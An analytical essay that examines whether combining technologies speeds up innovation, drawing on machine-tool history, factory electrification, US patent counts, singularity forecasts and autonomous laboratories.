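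In the baseline simulation, the chosen distance increases until AI performs about 80% of research tasks and then declines. Knowledge growth keeps rising because discoveries become frequent enough to make up for their smaller size. With parameters that make distant innovations bring larger gains but also attract many more competitors, the distance peaks at about 25% automation and knowledge growth peaks at about 70%, after which further automation slows growth. The parameters are illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. The turn toward closer combinations depends on the assumption that distant innovations create more opportunities for others. Bazzichi and colleagues prove that without this assumption, more automation would never shorten the distance.

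In an earlier version of the model, dated March 2026, full automation made the distance between combined ideas fall to zero, and AI undermined the creation of knowledge. This result followed almost directly from a formula that set AI's research power to zero when no human tasks remained. The latest version drops that formula, and the distance no longer collapses. It still declines, but only because of competition, and growth can continue despite the decline.

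Bazzichi and colleagues also found that companies tend to be too cautious from society's point of view. Each company weighs its own profits against the risk of displacement and ignores the benefit that later discoveries bring to everyone else. If automation and the number of research companies stayed the same, somewhat more distant combinations would raise welfare as long as a typical discovery multiplies the stock of knowledge by less than about 2.7.

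In the main model, automation can move the economy from one steady growth rate to another, but it cannot make growth speed up year after year. This result, too, follows from an assumption. Bazzichi and colleagues let the price of AI rise in proportion to the stock of knowledge, and therefore in step with wages. They justify this by supposing that workers produce AI with constant productivity, which means that AI never becomes cheaper relative to human researchers. In an appendix, they relax the assumption and simulate how distance, the number of companies and growth change as the relative price of AI varies.

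## Machine tools and factory electrification, 1840 to 1930

In most of the models above, an invention can be used to create others as soon as it exists. In American metalworking this often took decades, because someone had to bring the invention from one industry to another and rebuild the surrounding machinery, or even the factory, to suit it.

*Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg, 1963) draws the idea of technological convergence from the history of machine tools, the power-driven machines that cut or shape metal. Buyers use rifles, sewing machines and bicycles for different purposes, but all three contain small metal parts that a factory must turn, drill, mill and grind to nearly identical sizes.

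Until about 1840, American machine builders made whatever local customers ordered, since moving heavy machinery was expensive. Some textile machinery shops also built locomotives. Railroads then widened the market, so a firm could specialize in a narrow range of machines and sell them to many industries. Arms makers, who needed large numbers of identical parts, were among the first customers. Toolmakers then sold the same machines to sewing machine factories, whose requirements led to further improvements. By the time bicycle makers needed hubs and bearings, they could buy tools that earlier customers had helped improve. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned*, describes this as collective learning, which builds up knowledge in the industry that supplies the others.

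### The turret lathe and the grinding machine

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. A turret lathe holds several tools on a revolving head, so the operator can make several cuts without stopping to change tools. Frederick Howe had invented turret lathes at a private arms factory. During the Civil War he ran another arms factory, the Providence Tool Company's armory, which made rifles for the government, and he asked Joseph Brown of Brown and Sharpe, a Rhode Island firm, to build turret lathes for it. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) recounts that Brown added a turret that revolved by itself and a device that fed metal rod into the machine while it kept running. Brown and Sharpe also made sewing machines, so it used the improved lathe in its own plant as well as selling it.

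Christopher Spencer, a former worker at Colt's revolver factory, built a turret lathe to make sewing machine bobbins and realized afterwards that it contained the basic principle of a fully automatic lathe. Bicycle makers used new turret lathes to form wheel hubs. According to a machinist's memoir that Rosenberg cites, locomotive builders then adopted these lathes to make crankpins, so a solution could also spread from a newer industry to an older one.

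The grinding machine, which shapes metal with an abrasive wheel, took a similar route. In the 1870s Henry Leland, the head of Brown and Sharpe's sewing machine department, persuaded Brown to develop a versatile grinder. Bicycles soon created a new use for grinding, because ball bearings need hardened steel balls that are almost perfectly round and equal in size. Charles Norton, who had developed Brown and Sharpe's grinders, went on to build heavier ones for car factories, and Leland became president of Cadillac. One of Norton's machines reportedly did in 15 minutes crankshaft work that had taken skilled workers five hours by hand.

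Methods often moved with people in this way. Thomson identified 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers. Almost 70% of them left for other firms, including eleven who went into the car and tractor industries. Those who left took out most of their patents for their new employers or for companies they had founded.

McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, used Brown and Sharpe's shipping records to identify which industries bought the company's machine tools. The table shows four of those industries.

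| Years | Sewing and shoe machines | Bicycles | Electrical equipment | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–64 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1880–84 | 120 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 1890–94 | 93 | 32 | 157 | 0 |
| 1895–99 | 140 | 267 | 538 | 55 |
| 1900–04 | 253 | 78 | 797 | 268 |

When the bicycle boom ended, car makers took over as buyers of machine tools. Many factories that made bicycles in 1900 were making mostly cars by 1905. But the market had grown slowly. Brown and Sharpe earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools until 1885, and it shipped 23,658 machine tools between 1861 and mid-1905, more than half of them after the start of 1899. McDougall concludes that demand for light machine tools stayed fairly small until the 1890s, some three decades after Brown's main inventions. Sales records may understate the tools' early importance, because they omit the machines that manufacturers built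 for themselves. Of the lathe patents whose use Thomson could trace, 42% belonged to firms that used lathes to make other products and did not sell lathes.

### The pace of invention in metalworking

Thomson also counted American patents for metalworking lathes, the most common machine tool, and compared them with employment in the machinery industry. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

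| Years | Lathe patents per year | Machinery workers | Patents per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1836–46 | 0.7 | 13,000 | 5 |
| 1856–65 | 8.8 | 54,400 | 16 |
| 1870–71 | 24.5 | 82,700 | 30 |
| 1890–91 | 54.0 | 257,200 | 21 |
| 1920–21 | 91.5 | 772,800 | 12 |

The yearly number of lathe patents "accelerated greatly", as Thomson writes, but its percentage growth slowed. Patenting grew by about 14% a year between the first two periods, by 4% a year between 1870–71 and 1890–91, and by less than 2% a year after that. The early growth rate is uncertain because it starts from only about seven patents in a decade and because inventors left some important early machines unpatented, including the first milling machines and turret lathes. The later slowdown doesn't depend on those early figures. From 1870 to 1920, the number of machinery workers grew more than ninefold, while the number of lathe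 patents grew less than fourfold.

This is weak support for the invention claim. Inventors had far more machines and methods to combine in 1920 than in 1870, but they did not produce more lathe patents per worker. Patents are a crude measure, as the next section explains, and a mature machine such as the lathe may leave less to invent than a new one. A simpler explanation than recombination for the rise in total patents is that, with more machine tools in use, more people knew their faults and could earn money by correcting them. Patenting was also concentrated where firms built the tools. In 1900–21, Ohio, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and Connecticut had 29% of the country's machinery workers but 59% of its machine tool workers and 44% of its lathe patents.

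Most of the progress came in small steps. *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) cites research that found few changes in the basic forms of the main machine tools between 1850 and 1914, although many minor improvements together made them much faster and more precise. Rosenberg complained that Schumpeter had taught economists to look for dramatic breakthroughs and neglect the accumulation of small improvements.

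None of these studies measured an interaction between components, but they describe cases in which one probably existed. Engineers at the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that their milling cutters broke down before the machines reached full power. A stronger machine was therefore of little use without a stronger cutter, which would itself have been wasted on a weak machine. Around 1900, Frederick Taylor's research at Bethlehem Steel produced a cutting-tool steel that could make heavier cuts at twice the speed, but factories got the full benefit only after toolmakers had redesigned their machines over a long period. Measuring the interaction would have required timing the same job with old and new steel on both old and redesigned machines.

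### Electric motors in factories

The new steel needed more power, and electric motors could supply it at each machine. The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification a standard example of delayed gains with his 1990 essay "The Dynamo and the Computer", about why computers had spread through the economy without a visible rise in productivity. Factories first used electric motors in about 1884. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* puts motors at still less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1900, and Devine (1983) puts steam engines at around 80%. The electric share had passed 50% by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

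*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) compares this with total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital. In American manufacturing, it grew by about 0.7% a year from 1889 to 1909 and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. This surge came some 35 years after the first factory motors. Productivity growth also did not simply follow the electric share, which rose by more than 45 percentage points between 1900 and 1919 without a surge in productivity, and by less than 30 points during the surge of the next ten years.

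The explanation lies in how factories used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. At first, many owners kept the shafts but divided them into sections, each turned by its own motor. This arrangement, called group drive, saved some energy, but the machines still had to be placed along the shafts.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts and belts and put up lighter buildings, usually of one story, because the walls no longer had to support that equipment. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved faster and with less backtracking. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Factories therefore got more output from the same capital. Capital per unit of output rose in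 all seventeen major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but fell in fifteen of them during the 1920s.

Unit drive was already decades old by the 1920s. Some machine tools had individual motors by 1892, and Carlsson reports that the Baldwin locomotive works in Philadelphia converted some of its lathes in 1895 and took down the shafts above them. But toolmakers had to work out how a motor should handle changes of speed, gear and direction. Brown and Sharpe discussed this problem with General Electric in 1899, and General Electric successfully fitted individual motors to milling machines in 1901 and to grinding machines in 1904.

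Cost held back adoption even longer. A steam-powered plant that still worked well was usually not worth tearing down, and adding a motor to the old shafts brought only a small part of the benefit. Electricity became much cheaper after 1914–17, as large power stations replaced generators in individual factories. High investment in the 1920s then let many firms build new plants designed for electricity.

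This account implies a positive interaction between motors and layout. A motor without a new layout brought modest savings, and a steam engine with its shafts ruled out most of the new layouts. David and Wright found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more, but they did not measure the interaction because they had no comparable set of factories with each combination of power source and layout.

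The surge was also temporary. Productivity growth fell to about 2% a year in 1929–37, a period that includes the Great Depression. That was still well above the rate before 1909, so the record fits a large one-time gain and perhaps a lasting rise in the growth rate, but not growth that keeps speeding up.

### Objections to the electrification account

David and Wright leave out the war years to address the objection that the timing may owe more to the First World War than to motors, since wartime production distorts any comparison between 1919 and earlier years. Trend growth in output per worker rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. A lucky invention in one or two industries could not have produced such a broad improvement.

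The labor market is a more serious rival explanation. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to other prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to hire more carefully, keep workers longer and use them better. David and Wright accept this as a second, largely independent cause, and say that a purely technological explanation is inadequate. But they reject the idea that firms merely replaced expensive workers with machines. If firms had done only that, the industries with the fastest growth in output per worker should have had slower growth in output per unit of capital, but the two tended to rise together. This counts against simple substitution, although better management or newer plants could also have raised both.

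Other production methods spread at the same time, including Ford's assembly line, automated materials handling and continuous chemical processing. David and Wright treat them as "tributary" to electrification because they worked better with electric power or depended on it. This grouping is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come without these methods. Ford's Highland Park plant used both group drive and unit drive.

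Britain offers a partial test, because its factories electrified later and under different conditions. Capital per unit of output also fell in every British manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. But productivity growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9%. British wages had also jumped, so electric motors and expensive labor were not enough to produce a surge on the American scale. David and Wright point to the supply of high school graduates, who could learn a succession of new routines, and to American managers' longer experience with high wages. If they are right, the gains from electrification also depended on the workforce. But Britain was losing export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison cannot isolate the workforce's effect.

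Another objection to David's parallel with computers is that the slow spread of one technology is weak evidence about the next. *Computer and Dynamo* already described such transitions as dependent on chance and on the path taken. David and Wright go further, warning that similarities between adoption curves may be coincidental. They thought the history of the electric motor was a good reason not to write off the computer too early, but that it could not guarantee a productivity surge or show when it would come.

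## Two centuries of United States patents

The full US patent record covers every field since 1790, whereas lathe patents describe one machine in one industry. The record's classification system shows roughly which technologies each invention combined. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) label each patent with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. Each code consists of a broad class and a narrower subclass. For example, 505/160 stands for using materials that superconduct above 30 kelvin to test or measure the properties of things.

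*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treats these codes as components and each distinct set of codes as a combination. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. Five patents coded A, AB, AB, CDE and E, for instance, contain five components and four combinations. When the USPTO creates a code, it also relabels the older patents that fit, so a code has the same meaning throughout the record. But codes cover only what is new about an invention, so a patent on a better lamp filament need not carry a code for glass bulbs.

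### New combinations of old components

Of all patents granted between 1790 and 2010, 77% have at least two codes. In the 19th century nearly half had only one, but by the end of the period that share had fallen to about 12%. In the first decades almost every patent introduced a new code, partly because inventors were rushing to patent technologies that already existed. The numbers of patents, codes and combinations then grew exponentially at roughly the same rate until about 1870. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while the numbers of patents and combinations kept growing at similar rates.

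Studies disagree about how sharply growth in the number of codes slowed. Youn and colleagues put the number at about 150,000 by the late 19th century, which leaves only about 11,000 for the next hundred years. Bellina and colleagues found that the number rose by about the same amount each year until 1980. On either account, inventors after 1870 relied mostly on components others had used before.

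About 60% of new patents have a combination of codes that no earlier patent had, and this share stayed nearly constant for almost two centuries. Jones summarizes a different analysis by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, in which the share of patents based on a new combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. Some increase would be unsurprising even if inventors had not become more original, because a patent with six codes is more likely to have a new combination than a patent with two.

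The supply of combinations did not limit invention. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, more than a thousand times the number of patents ever granted, and far more sets of three or four. The more surprising finding is therefore that 40% of patents reuse an old combination, since inventors who picked codes at random would almost never repeat one. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors don't search at random. They return often to a few codes and combinations, and not simply to the oldest ones.

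Patent numbers allow a rough test of the pairwise model, in which the yearly number of inventions rises with the square of the total. According to FindLaw's *Issue Year and Patent Numbers Since 1836*, a copy of an official table, the first patent of 1900 was number 640,167, and the patent office issued about 24,700 that year. The last patent of 2010 was number 7,861,316, according to the USPTO's *Official Gazette of the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2022). The total had grown about 12-fold, so the model predicts about 150 times as many patents a year, or 3.7 million. The actual figure for 2010 was about 220,000, nine times as many as in 1900. The yearly number of patents thus grew more slowly than the total, and far more slowly than its square.

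Inventors also did not steadily combine more distant fields. Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes come from one class. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow. The share fell to about 30% in the decades after the Second World War, then rose again from around 1970 and was back at about 50% by 2010. The rise coincided with a surge in patenting, as the USPTO granted more than half of all its patents after 1980. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a clear breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in a single class. Class boundaries are a crude measure of distance, but if the surge had come from fields converging, one would expect the share of narrow combinations to have fallen.

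### The singularity forecast for 2027

Solé and colleagues nevertheless found hyperbolic growth in the latest part of the record. They assumed a date for the singularity, fitted the remaining parameters to the patent total, and tried other dates until they had the best match, which was 2027. On the resulting curve, the total in year t is proportional to

(2027 − t)^(−0.87)

This corresponds to z = 1.14 in their general equation, slightly more explosive than pure pairwise combination.

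The result depends on which years are included, and the paper is inconsistent about which ones it used. The text describes a fit to the years after 1980, with a margin of error of 0.09 on the exponent, but the graph's caption gives the years after 1950 and a margin of 0.06. Solé and colleagues admit in a footnote that choosing the years is "far from simple", because economic conditions and patent office decisions also affect the counts. They date the last phase of growth from 1990 but fitted it from 1980, because new management policies at the USPTO had caused a drop in patents.

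They also estimated how the yearly number of patents rises with the cumulative total, N, in three periods. During the Industrial Revolution it was proportional to N, which gives exponential growth. In the long middle period, which includes both world wars and the Great Depression, it was proportional to the square root of N, which gives slower than exponential growth. For the last period, the exponent is 2 in the text but 1.5 in the graph. Growth is hyperbolic in either case, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before with N² and 71% as long with N^1.5.

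The forecast singularity was 17 years away in 2010 and 7.7 years away in the spring of 2019. Since (17/7.7)^0.87 is about 2, the total should have doubled, from 7.9 million to 15.7 million. But the first patent issued on July 2, 2019 was number 10,334,771, according to the USPTO's *Official Gazette of the United States Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), so the total had risen by only 31%. The table also compares the forecast with exponential growth at 2.5% a year, the average rate from 1999 to 2010. All figures are in millions.

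| End of year | Hyperbolic fit | Growth of 2.5% a year | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 2018 | 13.7 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 22.8 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| 2025 | 51 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

The last total adds the yearly counts in *The Surprising Headline of 2025* (Crouch, 2025) to 12 million, the number of a patent the office issued in June 2024. The totals are slightly too high because the office never used 70,854 of the numbers, according to *Another Milestone*, a note by the patent law firm Harness IP. They also omit design patents, which protect the appearance of products, but there have been only about a million. Harness IP expects the office to issue patent number 13 million in June 2027, the same year the curve reaches infinity.

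The fitted curve was already too steep before 2010. It rises about 2.4-fold between 1980 and 2010, whereas the official total rose 1.85-fold. Solé and colleagues describe their data as patents filed, but allowing four years for examination does not explain the full difference, since the official total only doubled between 1984 and 2014.

Hyperbolic growth does not fit the patent data even if the predicted singularity is moved to a later date. In 2010 the total was growing by about 2.8% a year. Starting from that rate, the N² law gives a singularity around 2046, and the N^1.5 law gives one around 2080. By 2025, the total should have been growing by 4.8% a year under the N² law and 3.5% under the N^1.5 law. It actually grew by about 2.6%, less than in 2010.

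The total doesn't follow a simple exponential curve either, although Bellina and colleagues describe it as exponential since about 1860. It passed half a million in 1893, one million in 1911, two million in 1935, four million at the end of 1976 and eight million in 2011, so successive doublings took 18, 24, 42 and 35 years. At the 2025 pace, the next doubling, to 16 million, would take 25 years. The total's growth rate has therefore risen since the 1970s, after falling for most of a century. But the number of patents granted each year has stopped growing. Crouch puts it at about 325,800 in 2025, almost the same as in 2024, and describes a plateau since 2021. If the annual number stays there, the total will grow linearly, and the doubling from 16 to 32 million will take 49 years.

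### Whether unusual combinations pay

In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (2001), the management scholar Lee Fleming used citations from later patents to tell valuable combinations from useless ones. Patents with unfamiliar components or combinations received fewer citations on average, but new combinations produced both more failures and more breakthroughs.

If people use only the best result, a wider spread of values can make up for a lower average, as in the models of Jones and Kortum. Suppose the values follow a bell curve, with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 for familiar combinations, and an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 4 for unusual ones. The best of 100 familiar combinations will be worth about 15, and the best of 100 unusual ones about 19. An inventor who can make only one attempt does better on average with the familiar kind. A large company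 or an economy may do better with the unusual kind, provided someone can recognize the successes and discard the rest cheaply.

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) studied a similar question in science, using 17.9 million papers. It compared how often pairs of journals appeared together in papers' reference lists with how often they would by chance. Papers with mostly very conventional pairings and a few unusual ones were the most likely to become highly cited, with about twice the average paper's chance of being among the most cited 5%.

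Their comparison has the form of a factorial test. Roughly 9% of papers with both convention and novelty were highly cited, compared with 5% to 6% of papers with only one of them and 2% of papers with neither. Adding the two separate gains predicts about 9%, so there was no noticeable interaction on the additive scale. Multiplying them predicts about 15%, so the joint gain was sub-multiplicative. Convention and novelty each went with more citations, but neither made the other more effective. Because nobody assigned these features at random, the figures can't show that adding an unusual reference would improve a paper. Researchers with more skill or better-known colleagues may write more papers of this kind.

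### More research for the same rate of progress

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that research productivity had fallen in one field after another. If a growing stock of components made invention easier, it should have risen. The paper measured research productivity by dividing the percentage growth rate of a technology or an economy by the number of researchers working on it, adjusted for their cost. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s.

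The choice of scale matters here too. If chip density doubled every two years, it rose about three-million-fold over the 43 years to 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore added about 160,000 times as many transistors per researcher as one at the start. But the acceleration claim is about percentage growth, and the chip industry needed an 18-fold increase in research just to keep that growth constant. Recombination may still have contributed, since progress might have slowed or stopped without it, but it did not make the next doubling easier.

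*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* disputes the explanation that ideas have become scarcer. Earlier studies had pointed to falling numbers of patents per researcher, a pattern that also appears among publicly listed companies. But across all US firms, the paper finds that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. When patents are weighted by citations, or only breakthroughs are counted, the ratio rises among listed companies too. On this view, economists need to explain why more ideas have not brought faster growth.

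The two findings are compatible if each new idea now adds a smaller percentage improvement, as in Jones's combinatorial model, where a typical new idea is only slightly better than the best existing one. In a simple version of that model, the number of patents per researcher stays constant, while each researcher's contribution to percentage growth can keep falling. This would support the view that a larger stock of ideas yields more inventions, but not the inference that progress will speed up.

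### Changes in law and office practice

Whether a rise in patents per dollar means more ideas depends on the requirements for getting a patent. Jones notes that legal reforms since 1980 may have changed these requirements so much that patents from 1980 and 2020 are not comparable. The reforms do not explain all of the growth, since patenting also rose between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes, with a weighted average of 3.6% a year across all classes. Jones also uses a measure by Kelly and colleagues, who used software to search the text of patents for "breakthroughs", which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The number of breakthroughs per year was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, then rose about eightfold by 2002. Computers and electronics account for much of the increase. Without them, breakthroughs grew by 2% a year from 1950 to 2002, instead of 3.9%.

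Foreign inventors received 52% of the patents granted in 2019, so part of the long rise in US patents reflects companies abroad seeking protection in the American market. An invention made in Japan or China enters the US record only if its owner thinks a US patent is worth the cost.

The recent plateau may reflect the patent office's pace as much as inventors' output. Schliep (2025) reported in *US Patent Grants Increase In 2024 After 4-Year Downswing* that grants fell for four years before rising in 2024, while the office received a record number of applications. Squires (2026), the head of the USPTO, told Congress that applications rose by another 2% in fiscal 2025, to about 475,000, and that the office had reduced its backlog of unexamined applications. When examiners work through a backlog, grants rise even if people invent no more than before. According to the USPTO, Squires has also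 linked the growth in applications to new guidance and to a precedent called Desjardins. That decision favored patents on machine-learning methods, so AI patents could multiply after it even if AI progressed no faster.

Patent counts can also stay flat while technology improves greatly. US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, although commercial radio broadcasting began after 1915 and the personal computer appeared before 1985. Patents do not record how fast a chip runs or how many problems a program solves. Patent classification codes show that an inventor combined two technologies, but not how well either would have worked alone, so even a perfect count of combinations could not measure an interaction between them.

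## Forecasts that separate technologies will converge, 2002 to 2026

Enough time has passed to check the older forecasts that separate technologies would converge. One of the best known is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002), which Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. It predicted that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would merge and greatly extend human abilities.

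### The 2002 report and its record

Roco and Bainbridge started from the idea that nature is unified at the scale of billionths of a meter. Living cells, computer chips and new materials all consist of atoms and molecules, so instruments that measure and arrange matter at that scale should be useful in every field. They expected the mathematics of complex systems to then connect molecules to cells, brains and societies. In a verse in the report, cognitive scientists think of something, nanotechnologists build it, biologists put it to use, and computer scientists monitor and control it.

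This resembles Rosenberg's account of industries that shared machine tools, except that rifle and bicycle makers had the same practical problem, cutting metal precisely. Brains and batteries both consist of atoms, but a method for improving one won't necessarily help with the other.

The report listed twenty benefits that could arrive within 10 to 20 years, or by about 2022. Some are too vague to check, such as robots that are "far more useful". Six that are easier to check had mixed results.

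| Expected by about 2022 | Situation in 2022 | Main source of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fast links between brains and machines transform factory work and control cars | A few dozen research patients had long-term implants | Decoding software |
| Comfortable wearable sensors track people's health and surroundings | Common for heart rate and movement, rare for pollutants | Electronics |
| Anyone anywhere can get tailored information instantly | About two thirds of people were online | Computing and telecommunications |
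| The body resists biological threats and ageing better | New vaccines, but US life expectancy was about 77, as in 2002 | Biotechnology with nanotechnology, for the vaccines |
| People control the genetics of humans, animals and crops, with wide ethical agreement | Precise gene editing, but no such agreement on human embryos | Biology |
| Bases and profitable mining in space | Reusable rockets, but no bases or mines | Rocket engineering |

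The two predictions that came closest, wearable sensors and access to information, did so mainly because of progress within information technology. A smartwatch combines older parts, such as a light sensor, a motion sensor, a battery and a radio, and its optical method of measuring the pulse dates from the 1930s. But the main change after 2002 was that electronics became smaller and cheaper and used less power.

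Crediting nanotechnology instead would make every later advance in computing count as convergence, including those that chip engineers would have made without any contact with the other fields. Nanotechnology usually means working with structures of 1 to 100 nanometers, and chipmakers have produced features that small since the early 2000s. Cognitive science has a better claim to some of the credit. Psychologists helped develop the artificial neural networks behind today's translation software, but they did much of that work in the 1980s, before the forecast.

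Brain implants joined the fields more directly. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) described a woman with a paralyzing disease whose implant let a computer turn her attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute. That was 3.4 times the previous record for such a device but less than half the speed of normal conversation. With a large vocabulary, the computer got about 24% of the words wrong, which fell to about 17% when the researchers reprocessed the same brain recordings with a better language model. Surgeons had first implanted this type of electrode in a paralyzed person to connect the brain to a computer in 2004. The device needed both the electrodes and the software, but much of the recent improvement came from the software.

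Messenger RNA vaccines are the best evidence for Roco and Bainbridge's forecast. Messenger RNA carries instructions for making a protein, but the body quickly destroys it and little of it enters cells unaided. Fatty particles about 100 nanometers wide protect the RNA and carry it in. Empty particles produce no immunity to a virus and bare RNA produces little, so the combination has an emergent gain. The first COVID-19 vaccine of this kind was authorized in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Government money, overlapping trials and earlier research on coronaviruses also sped up the work. The vaccines involved only two of the report's four fields, so they give little support to its larger claim that all four would advance together.

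### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The 2002 report predicted particular benefits, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed a general law of progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people expect too little of the future because they assume the present rate of change will continue, when the rate is rising. According to the law, evolution, first of living things and then of technology, uses the products of each stage to create the next. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil gave the example of computers, which engineers first designed on paper and now design using other computers.

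According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, a method such as shrinking transistors provides exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a fundamentally different method replaces it. Kurzweil told Edge that Moore's law, the regular shrinking of transistors on chips, was the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

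The law also holds that the rate of exponential growth grows exponentially. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by the time of writing. Such growth accelerates even on a logarithmic scale but, unlike hyperbolic growth, has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a period of change too fast for people to follow.

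In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the 21st century will see 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. That figure credits each decade with the rate reached at its end, whereas letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 15,000 years. A more serious difficulty is that progress has no agreed unit. Counting milestones depends on who draws up the list, and people remember more of the recent ones.

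Computing speed per dollar is easier to check. The 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics chip that went on sale in late 2022 for $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The forecast was nearly 400 times higher per dollar. It was about 50 times higher than the chip's speed per dollar in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that many AI programs can use. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022) found that the performance per dollar of graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Growth was still exponential, but the doubling time had become longer.

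The claim about successive methods fared better. Around 2005, processors stopped getting much faster at doing one calculation after another because higher speeds made them too hot. Chipmakers turned to doing many calculations at once, and graphics chips, originally made for video games, became the main hardware for AI. This looks like the handover that Kurzweil described, but such handovers are not guaranteed. Jet engines replaced propellers when propellers approached their limits, yet airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Concorde flew twice as fast and left service in 2003 without a successor. Looking only at computing makes such handovers seem more reliable than they are, because computing is a field where replacements kept arriving.

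Kurzweil's law also provides only limited support for recombination. Replacing an old method with a new one does not combine the two. Calling innovation "multiplicative, not additive" means that each improvement multiplies performance by some factor. The improvements need not interact, and multiplication by itself gives only exponential growth. Any acceleration beyond that has to come from feedback, in which better computers help engineers design better computers. That feedback was real, but the chip industry still needed ever more researchers to keep its doubling time constant.

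### Combination, convergence and compounding

The World Economic Forum's 2025 framework is closer to the recombination argument. It builds on Brian Arthur's view of technology and defines three stages: "combination" integrates distinct technologies, "convergence" restructures value chains (the sequence of companies that turn materials into finished products), and "compounding" brings network effects and changes whole groups of connected businesses.

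None of these stages requires a combination to perform better than its parts. Putting cameras into phones restructured the photography business, although early phone cameras took worse pictures than separate cameras. People used them because they always had their phones with them. Network effects are another separate mechanism. A messaging service becomes more useful as more people join, even if its technology never changes. In finance, compounding is ordinary exponential growth, not acceleration.

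The evidence is mostly opinion. The World Economic Forum surveyed 2,000 senior executives in 18 countries and 10 industries and consulted technologists, academics, policymakers and civil society leaders. Executives know what their companies are buying and what they hope to gain, but a manager whose factory installed robots and AI together has not seen what either would have achieved alone. Surveying 2,000 such managers does not provide that comparison. The Forum's 2026 remark about step changes is also an impression, and a threshold could explain such changes.

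The choice of cases adds to the problem. The World Economic Forum's report presents 23 combinations in eight fields (Gülen, 2025). The Forum calls its examples "standout" combinations, and they include cognitive robots, which use AI to perceive and plan, and digital twin ecosystems, which link virtual copies of real machines or buildings (World Economic Forum, 2025). A list of standouts can show investors where to look, but not how often combinations succeed. To measure that, the Forum would have had to list combinations in advance and track the failures too.

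A factorial test of a single case would be simpler. To test cognitive robots, a factory could run some production lines with ordinary robots, some with AI that only advises the staff, some with both and some with neither.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Automated laboratories are one of the most advanced examples of AI joined to robots. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California makes inorganic powders, such as oxides that might be useful in batteries. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* describes how physics calculations select the target materials, machine learning proposes recipes, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. Software then identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which shows how its crystals scatter X-rays. If too little of the target has formed, an active-learning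 program uses the results so far to choose another recipe.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab's robots had made 41 of 58 target materials (71%) in 17 days. Of the 41, 35 were made with recipes that the software had based on published work. Active learning, which used experimental results to propose new recipes, found a working recipe for the other six. On these figures, it raised the success rate from 60% to 71%, a useful gain.

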